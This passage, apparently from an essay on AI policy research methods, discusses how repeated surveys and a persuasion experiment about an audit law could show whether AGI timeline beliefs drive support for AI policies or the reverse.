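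The same problem would affect a survey that found a correlation between short timelines and support for a pause. Surveying the same people again a year later would help, since it would show whether their timelines changed before their policy views did. But an event such as the attack on Hugging Face could change both, and timelines might just change faster.

A separate experiment could test the reverse effect, whether supporting a policy changes people's timelines. Researchers could give half of the participants a persuasive argument for an audit law, perhaps based on the public's right to know what companies are building, that mentions neither dates nor dangers. They would then ask everyone when they expect AGI. If the people who read the argument gave earlier dates than the rest, support for the law would be influencing their timelines.
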